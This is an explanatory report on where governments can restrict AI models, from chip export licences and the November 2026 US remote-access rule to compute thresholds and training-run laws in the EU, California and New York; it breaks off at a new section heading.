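# Restricting AI models before training and after release: where control is possible and where it is lost

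## The stages of a model's life and who controls each

Governments can restrict an AI model before it exists by acting on the chips, data centres and developers needed to train it. Once it is finished, they can also act on the companies that host it, the businesses that build on it and the people who use it. The two approaches face different obstacles, mostly because of what a model physically is.

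A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Developers find the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. During training, computers run huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the weights when its output is wrong. Using the finished model, for example to plan a trip or correct code, is called inference and does not change the weights. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

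A stage in a model's life is a chokepoint if the activity a government wants to restrict must pass through it and few enough actors control it for the government to police them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) sorts the targets of governance into data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. These categories are too broad to show who controls what, because "deployment" covers a website that stores model files, a company that runs models for paying customers, and a person who runs a model on a laptop. This section divides a model's life into nine stages.

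### From chip factory to user

A model's life begins with compute, or computing power. Engineers measure the compute used in a job such as a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. They measure a facility's compute by the number and speed of its chips. US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, which corresponds to just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

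Very few companies can produce such chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. It also puts Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processor design above 90%. The market figures date from 2020 to 2023, so the exact shares will have changed. A government with authority over any one of these firms can forbid sales to a country, require a licence for each export or make sellers register where every chip goes.

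The chips then go into data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 sites above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Outside China, most of those able to train large models belonged to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent the machines to others. A government can therefore also act through the data centre operator, by ordering it to report large clusters of chips, check who its customers are, and cut a customer off.

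A training run has two parts. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then adapts the model for use, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model at a small fraction of the original cost. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a cheaper way to get some of the same abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the field small. Sastry and colleagues counted only "tens of organizations" at the frontier.

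The number of models trained with very large amounts of compute is growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. A government can still order the developers of this many models to give notice of a training run, share test results or stop.

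Training produces a file of weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the US company Meta, has 405 billion weights and takes up about 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it fits on an ordinary hard disk. While the file stays private, only the developer and any cloud companies that store it can protect it, and a government can set security standards for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

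Next the developer decides what to do with the file. The choice belongs to one company, sometimes to a handful of people in it. The safety report lays out seven degrees of access:

- The developer keeps the model entirely to itself.
- People use it through one application.
- Outside programmers can send it requests through an application programming interface (API).
- Customers can also fine-tune it through the API.
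- Anyone can download the weights.
- Anyone can download weights, data and code, with limits on use.
- Anyone can download everything and use it freely.

The division that matters for control is between the fourth and fifth items. In the first four, the weights stay with the developer or its chosen partners, and any users reach a hosted model over the internet. From the fifth item on, the model is open-weight.

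*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a slightly stricter standard for models used in research, which also requires a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Neither definition amounts to "open source", a label that many companies use loosely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Because a misuser would want to alter the model, an open-weight release is open enough to matter for control. A government could require safety tests before such a release, require the release to be gradual, or forbid it.

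People usually share open weights through a repository, a site that stores them for download. The main one is Hugging Face, where Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models. GitHub also hosts models. Because there are so few of these sites, a court or ministry can order them to take a model down. A takedown makes copies harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

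Many users of open-weight models never download them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on one's own hardware, from managed hosting, where another organisation supplies the machines. Serving companies provide managed hosting. They run open-weight models and sell access, usually by the token (a word or piece of a word). A government can order a serving company to identify customers, keep logs, filter requests or drop a model. The developer of a hosted model often serves it itself. The number of serving companies has no natural limit, since a downloaded model and a rented server are enough to start one.

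A deployer uses a model in a product or in its own operations, like a retailer whose customer-service chatbot runs on another firm's model. Any organisation can be a deployer. Governments regulate deployers much as they regulate businesses in general, through sector rules and liability, and can require safeguards such as human approval of important decisions. The user comes last. Governments can prohibit particular acts by users and prosecute people who commit them, mostly after the fact.

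### Four tests of control, and a fifth

The case for intervening at the chip stage rests on four properties that, according to Sastry and colleagues, compute has to a greater degree than any other ingredient of AI.

Detectability is how easily an outsider can notice the activity. A large AI cluster draws megawatts of power, needs industrial cooling and fills buildings that show up on satellite images. The paper concedes that an owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines.

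Excludability is the ability to keep someone from using a resource. The person who holds a chip can disconnect it, and only one customer can use it at a time. Neither is true of data, algorithms and weights once they are published, because a copy costs almost nothing and removing the original leaves the copies intact. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

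A regulator can quantify compute because chips have published speeds and an inspector can count them, whereas researchers' talent has no comparable unit. But a cluster's owner can measure a training run far better than outsiders can. To find large models from little-known developers, Epoch AI searched benchmark tables for scores at least as good as those of weaker models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This method would miss a large run that produced a mediocre or secret model. Even a precise compute figure doesn't establish how dangerous a model is, since compute only roughly tracks capability.

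The remaining property is concentrated supply, which means there are few suppliers and newcomers cannot easily join them. For example, ASML's most advanced machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration. They rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration. The medium rating for excludability looks like an average of two very different situations. A developer can shut anyone out of a model whose weights it keeps, but loses that ability once it publishes them.

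That gap is why this reference adds a fifth test, reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo a mistake. The other four cover how easily a government can get hold of something, but not what happens if it acts too late. If it acts late on a hosted model, the harm already done remains, but the host can still change the model for everyone at once or, as Solaiman and colleagues note of API access, block a user at any time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the release of model weights as irreversible, because no one can call in all the copies. Chips fall somewhere between the two. A seller cannot easily get back a chip it has shipped, but it can refuse the next order, and old chips lose value as faster ones appear.

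### What training and running cost

The control a government gains by monitoring compute depends on how much compute each activity needs. Two approximations cover most of these needs. In them, N is the number of parameters (also called weights) that the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the cost from the arithmetic inside a transformer, the design behind most current language models. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by some input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so one pass through the model, the forward pass, costs about 2N. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change to reduce the error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, another 4N. So:

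training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

The parameter count N can be ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because they send each token through only some of their weights. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, counts only the active parameters for such models, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also defines N as active parameters. The inactive parameters still take up memory, which is a separate constraint on running a model.

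Suppose a developer finishes a training run and then uses the same amount of compute for inference. Dividing the training compute, 6ND, by the inference compute per token, 2N, gives 3D. The developer could therefore process about three times as many tokens as the training data contained, regardless of the model's size. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) uses the same ratio in another form, with one training step equal to three forward passes.

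Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Inference takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the same amount of compute could process 30 trillion tokens. If training took 100 days, the cluster could afterwards process 300 billion tokens a day, or 300 million exchanges at 1,000 tokens for each question and answer.

Real services would handle fewer exchanges, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass but must write its answer one token at a time, as the cost model in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reflects. The chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so they spend much of the time waiting unless the operator processes many users' requests together. If the cluster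 in the example did only a tenth as much useful arithmetic when generating text as in training (a figure chosen for illustration), it could still handle 30 million exchanges a day.

Long inputs also reduce the total. The 2N rule omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which Kaplan and colleagues could ignore because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. In their formula, this computation equals the rest of the forward pass when the text is twelve times as long as the model's internal width. At 120,000 tokens, a model with a width of 10,000 therefore needs twice as much compute per token as the 2N rule gives.

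In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, the model has to generate answers for developers to score. *sGPO* (2026) puts the compute for one common version at about 10N per token, with 2N to generate the answer, 2N to check it against a reference copy of the model and 6N to update the weights. That is five times the compute of plain inference. A developer who trains this way therefore runs the model in bulk before the model has any customers.

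So anyone who can train a large model can also run it at scale, and a government that can see and stop large training runs can also see the machines that could serve millions of users. But hardware that can run a large model may be far too weak to train one. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that eight H100s are enough to run Llama 3.1 405B in a compressed 8-bit form. The same eight chips would need about 24 years to train the much smaller model in the example above, even at their full theoretical speed.

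Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80 to 90% of the AI computing workload. But that total is the sum of many small jobs, and one person running one copy needs little compute. Rules on compute are therefore much easier to apply to the large providers of a published model than to someone who runs it privately, a weakness that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

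The table rates each stage on the five tests, and "high" always means that control is easier. On the original four tests, the ratings for chips and data centres follow Sastry and colleagues' ratings of compute, and those for private weights follow their ratings of a trained model. The other ratings are this report's own judgement.

| Stage | Who acts | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentrated supply | Reversibility |
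|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few firms | High | High | High | High | Medium: sellers can stop only future sales |
| Data centre | A few large cloud companies, some other owners | High | High | High | High | High: the operator can cut access |
| Training run | Tens of developers, and rising | Medium: the site is visible, the job is not | High | High for the operator, medium for outsiders | High | High: the developer can stop the run |
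| Private weights file | The developer and its cloud partners | Low | Medium | Low | High | High until someone copies it |
| Decision to release | One developer per model | High | High before publication, none after | Low | High | High if hosted, none if open-weight |
| Repository | A few main sites | High | Low: copies exist elsewhere | High | High | Low |
| Serving company | No fixed limit | Medium | High over its own customers | High: it bills by the token | Low | High for its own service |
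| Deployer | Any organisation | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| User | Almost a billion people | High if hosted, low if local | High if hosted, low if local | High if hosted, low if local | Low | Low: harm comes before the penalty |

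## Restricting training through chips and rented computing power

To prevent a training run, a government has to withhold something the developer needs. Chips are the strongest candidate because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, they are easier to detect, withhold and count than the other inputs, and fewer companies supply them. A developer who is short of chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer. But chip controls limit only how much a developer can train, not what it trains, and they work slowly because chips that have already shipped keep running for years. The United States uses chip controls the most, mainly against China.

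### Licences for selling chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the controls in October 2023. A supplier needs a licence to export a covered chip from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. A transfer within a country includes a change in who uses the chip or what it is used for, as the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad explains in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026). Much of the newest US rule depends on this definition.

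Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its total processing performance and related measures, such as performance per unit of chip area. AnJie Broad's list of covered products includes Nvidia chips from the older A100 to the B300, as well as AMD's MI300X. The controls also apply to chips that factories in Taiwan make with US technology. Those chips stay under US law even after a foreign company builds them into its own servers, according to The National Law Review (2026).

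Section 744.23 of the export regulations also requires a licence for chips "for an entity" if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. Without this rule, a Chinese company could get around a ban on shipments to China by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and taking delivery there. Iran and North Korea are also on the embargo list, but in practice the debate is almost entirely about Chinese companies.

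The US government loosened its policy on direct sales in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US customers, the buyer must show adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. Chinese developers can therefore apply to buy H200s, but cannot count on getting them when they plan a training run.

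### The gap left by renting

These controls applied to the physical transfer of chips, but did not clearly cover a Chinese company that rented time over the internet on chips located outside China.

For years the US government advised that such rentals were legal. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an official opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau reasoned that a company selling computing capacity ships no hardware or software to its customer, so no export takes place.

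Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what their economies would suggest, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies there built data centres to sell computing power into China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but the article points out that there was little reason to smuggle them when renting them appeared to be lawful.

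At least one leading Chinese model seems to have depended on such rentals. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (RIN 0694-AK50), tries to close the gap. Companies have had to comply since it took effect on 19 November 2026, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order on terminology. Most of the close readings so far come from law firms whose clients sell chips or run data centres, so their complaints that a provision is unclear or excessive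 may reflect their clients' interests.

The central provision, a new section 744.24, requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned, so at 15,800 per chip, the threshold is about 760 H100s. KIberblick rounds this to 750, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close US ally. AnJie Broad reads the rule as covering only cloud services outside the United States, so it would not apply to a Chinese company that rents machines there.

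WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The government never enforced it, and the new rule formally repeals it, including its controls on model weights.

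AnJie Broad finds that the text can be read in two ways on what counts towards the 12 million threshold. The threshold could apply to the capacity available to a single Chinese customer, or to the combined capacity available to all of a data centre's Chinese customers. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, the operator is far below the threshold on the first reading but over it on the second.

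Splitting chips between buildings does not keep a developer below the threshold if the buildings work as one, because the rule adds together "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a whole. Common ownership is not enough to link two sites, according to AnJie Broad. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators would seem to stay below the threshold at every one, but connecting the four small clusters for a single training run would be good evidence that they were linked.

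The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia legally bought 2,000 H100s for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer. The bureau treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that US-owned data centres are not exempt. Until now, the government's main opportunity to refuse was before the sale. Under section 744.24, it claims authority over the chips for as long as they are in use, though it still has to find out who is using them.

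#### What suppliers have to know

The licence requirement depends on what a supplier "knows", but the rules make it harder for suppliers to avoid it by not asking. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Suppliers must also obtain information about a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, and the supplier fails to resolve the doubt, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew.

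The checks must extend beyond the data centre's tenants. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, which extends the requirement to a non-Chinese tenant that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. A chip seller may therefore need to know about the companies its customer's tenants deal with. Existing contracts may not entitle anyone to that information, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

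Whether the rule applies to a company depends more on where it is headquartered than on who works there. AnJie Broad notes that a Chinese founder, Chinese employees or a minority Chinese shareholder do not by themselves bring a company under the rule, and that registering in a third country does not exempt a company that is otherwise covered.

#### Five countries and a deadline

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the size of the data centre. The bureau sees an unusually high risk in these countries that chips will be diverted to forbidden users. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the product, quantity, processing performance and parties involved, but section 744.24 still applies to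 them. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

Data centres that were already providing this much capacity to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. AnJie Broad stresses that they must have the licence by then, not merely have applied. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that guidance the bureau released on 1 December confirms the date for some existing operators and says officials will review requests case by case. Under the rule, an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". AnJie Broad thinks that fines or a place on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, are also possible.

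### Training and inference under the rule

The bureau says it wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on US chips, but its control also covers running models. Section 744.24 applies according to how much computing capacity Chinese companies can access, and the preamble explains the threshold by referring to the "training or running" of advanced models. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to answer its customers' questions needs them to be supplied under a licence, just as it would if it rented them for training.

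The exemption in section 744.24 depends on what the computing capacity is used for, but it does not distinguish between training and inference. It covers capacity that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. The data centre's supplier must report the arrangement. According to WilmerHale, a system designed or used to generate new content does not qualify, which excludes chatbots and coding models.

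The rule does not distinguish training from inference, which makes practical sense because the same chips can do both. A tenant could declare that it was serving customers and start a training run the next day. An operator might notice the difference in how the chips communicate, but a chip seller on another continent would not. However, a simple capacity limit also restricts ordinary commercial use of finished models.

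### What 750 H100s can train

The threshold is low for training a leading model from scratch and fairly generous for improving an existing one, as a calculation makes clear.

On 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s have a combined top speed of about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. No training run keeps every chip fully busy, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption for a well-run job, the cluster does about 2.96 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second:

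10²⁵ ÷ (2.96 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 390 days

The table applies the same speed to three training runs. The smallest trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The second uses as much compute as the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties, and the third uses the amount that Grok-3 was the first model to pass, by Epoch AI's count.

| Training run | Compute | Time on 750 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
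|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 8 months | About 1,800 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 13 months | About 2,900 |
| Level first passed by Grok-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10 years | About 29,000 |

These figures assume that the chips run day and night without failures and are used only for the final training run. Developers also spend compute on experiments and abandoned attempts, which would make the real times longer. Using 8-bit arithmetic would about halve the times if utilisation stayed at 40%, because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The TPP would not change, because it is speed multiplied by the number of bits.

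Even with the faster arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than five years, by which time the model would be long out of date. A developer below the threshold can't realistically compete at that scale on one rented cluster, but it can still do a lot of fine-tuning. In 30 days the same 750 chips deliver about 7.7 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on a further 1.3 trillion tokens. A Chinese developer with a good model, its own or somebody else's, could improve it substantially without anyone in the chain needing a licence under section 744.24. In the five listed countries, the supplier might still need a licence for the chips themselves.

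### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers disagree with the bureau on two points, and the answers could affect different groups of companies.

One question is whether the bureau may regulate rentals at all. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is about exports. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over access through the cloud. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The bill has not become law. By acting anyway, the bureau invites the argument that it lacks the authority it had sought.

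The bureau calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. On this view, the bureau is still regulating chips, and the rental only determines whether a shipment or change of use needs a licence. That argument looks strongest for new sales, where a chip crosses a border and the government attaches a condition to it. It looks weaker when a data centre that already has its chips signs up a new tenant, because only the user has changed. WilmerHale also observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

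The other dispute is over whether earlier rentals were legal. The bureau claims that section 744.23, the rule on Chinese parents, has always covered some rentals, for example when a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre. "Primary" means using more than half of the total compute. As Holland & Knight quote it, this test has no minimum size, so it could cover a data centre well below 12 million TPP. The bureau advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claim contestable, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 give the companies an obvious defence. If the bureau is right, however, some existing rentals were illegal before November, and the 90-day transition may not protect them.

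### Delays to Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5

The best evidence so far of an effect on Chinese developers is a late November 2026 Reuters story about Moonshot and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The person said that capacity inside China could not fill the gap and that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

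Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Two people said it was late, and one of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The company still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

All of these people spoke anonymously, neither company had commented, and the dates in 2027 are forecasts. Moonshot's forecast is best read as its bad case, because it assumes a complete loss of overseas computing. The rule does not require that, since officials may grant licences and rentals below the threshold can continue.

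The rule probably did not cause much of the delay that had already happened. GLM-5.5 was due in the month the rule took effect, and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until February. A training run due to finish in November had needed its chips long before then. Suppliers may have pulled back before the rule took effect, but the source attributed the existing delay to distillation safeguards.

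Those safeguards also complicate the forecasts. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, and both it and OpenAI have tried to block the practice. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards mainly slow post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing would hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. This distinction is sensible, but GLM-5.5 doesn't fit it well, because distillation safeguards reportedly delayed that model even though it is a flagship. If Kimi K4 does arrive in mid-2027, the delay alone won't show how much the chip rule contributed.

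Moonshot is already looking for other compute. Reuters reported that it has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe would only partly avoid US restrictions, because section 744.24 applies there too. A European data centre with US chips could rent Moonshot a small cluster without a licence, but the data centre's suppliers would need one for a large cluster.

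### Smuggling, Chinese chips and lost sales

Closing the legal rental market could make smuggling more attractive. When Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they had less reason to pay a smuggler's premium and go without the manufacturer's support. Smuggled chips are also harder to trace than rented ones, which stay in a known building with an operator who keeps customer records. The bureau responded to the smuggling risk by requiring licences for the five countries, so that officials can examine a shipment before it reaches the places they consider most risky.

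Smuggling weakens chip controls less for the largest training runs than for smaller ones. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would have to collect about 29,000 H100s, or more than 3,600 servers with eight chips each, and install them together. That would be difficult to hide from suppliers and investigators. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European law begins to impose extra duties, needs about 370 such servers, which a determined network of intermediaries could more plausibly deliver.

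A longer-term objection is that the restrictions create customers for Chinese chipmakers. Every developer that loses access to Nvidia chips has a reason to make Chinese ones work, and its improvements to the software will help other developers use them. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

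However, Triolo said that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training. Moonshot's reported fear of losing overseas access also suggests that it lacks good substitutes at home. Triolo expects the effects to differ between companies, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips while others already combine Nvidia with domestic hardware. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can, the rule will have briefly delayed Chinese developers and produced a stronger competitor. If they fall well short, the controls will limit the size of Chinese models for longer.

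American companies and their partners also stand to lose business. Nvidia has told partners to stop supplying servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo in *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). The same article reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that licensing problems could delay data centre projects, reduce their income and lower the value of the chips that lenders hold as security.

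Supporters can answer that most customers are not Chinese companies and that sales to them can continue, though sales in the five listed countries need a licence unless the recipient is American. Some lost revenue is also intended, since the government wants to prevent large rentals that help Chinese developers train their next flagship models. The objection is stronger in light of the January policy. Officials may now license H200s for delivery to China, where the US government is unlikely to be able to inspect them, while a data centre in Malaysia needs permission to rent out the same chips, even though its operator can monitor them and the US government can question the operator. The two policies are compatible only if the bureau uses its case-by-case discretion consistently. Its first large batch of decisions on existing rentals is due by 17 February 2027.

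## Licensing developers and regulating large training runs

Export controls do little to restrict the leading US developers, which may lawfully buy all the chips they can afford. To influence what those companies train, a government has to regulate the companies or their training runs. So far governments have mostly asked developers for information. None of the four main laws on large models, in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, requires a developer to get permission before training one. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

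### Four legal instruments

A compute threshold is a number that determines which models or developers a law covers, though people often talk about it as if it were a restriction. The law can then require anything from a form to a complete halt. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using the threshold as a first filter to trigger closer scrutiny. The table separates the instruments a law can apply to the models or developers it covers.

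| Instrument | What the developer must do | When | If the developer refuses | If the government objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a training run | Tell the government about the run | Before the run, or soon after it passes the threshold | Usually a fine | The run goes on unless another law lets officials stop it |
| Duties triggered by a threshold | For example, test the model, protect its weights, publish a safety plan and report incidents | At set points, mostly around release | A fine or an order to comply | Officials can enforce the listed duties but cannot forbid the run as such |
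| Licence to train | Apply, show that it meets the conditions and wait | Before the run | Training without a licence is illegal | The run cannot start |
| Cap or ban | Stay below the limit | At all times | The run is illegal | There is nothing to decide, apart from any exceptions |

Notification and licensing can involve the same paperwork, but only a licensing requirement stops a developer from proceeding if the government never answers. Several recent US proposals fall in between, because they would let officials halt a model but would treat it as lawful until they did.

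A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but the estimate depends on which computation is included. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning and synthetic data, its model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP under the Act but not by the usual count.

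### The law as it stands

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. Since developers reserve their computing power in advance, the duty can arise before the run ends. Of the laws in force, the Act is the closest to a notification law for training runs. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before continuing.

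The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly concern access to the market. The Act largely exempts research and development done before a model is put on the market, so a company could train a very large model and keep it for its own use outside Europe with little risk of enforcement under the Act.

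California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report by the time they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but cannot refuse a training run under the law.

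New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but shortens the general deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register, but registration doesn't give the state a veto over what they train. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on disclosure rather than permits.

One developer's approach to compliance shows how little of this regulation applies to models in training. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets both the Californian and the European rules. Under the framework, the company's risk assessments apply to models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally".

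The United States once came closer to supervising training itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed officials to collect reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if developers trained them mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made companies report both planned and ongoing training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. California's SB 1047 would have gone further in one respect, by requiring developers to put a safety protocol and a shutdown mechanism in place before they began training a model. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

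### Proposals for a licence or a power to stop

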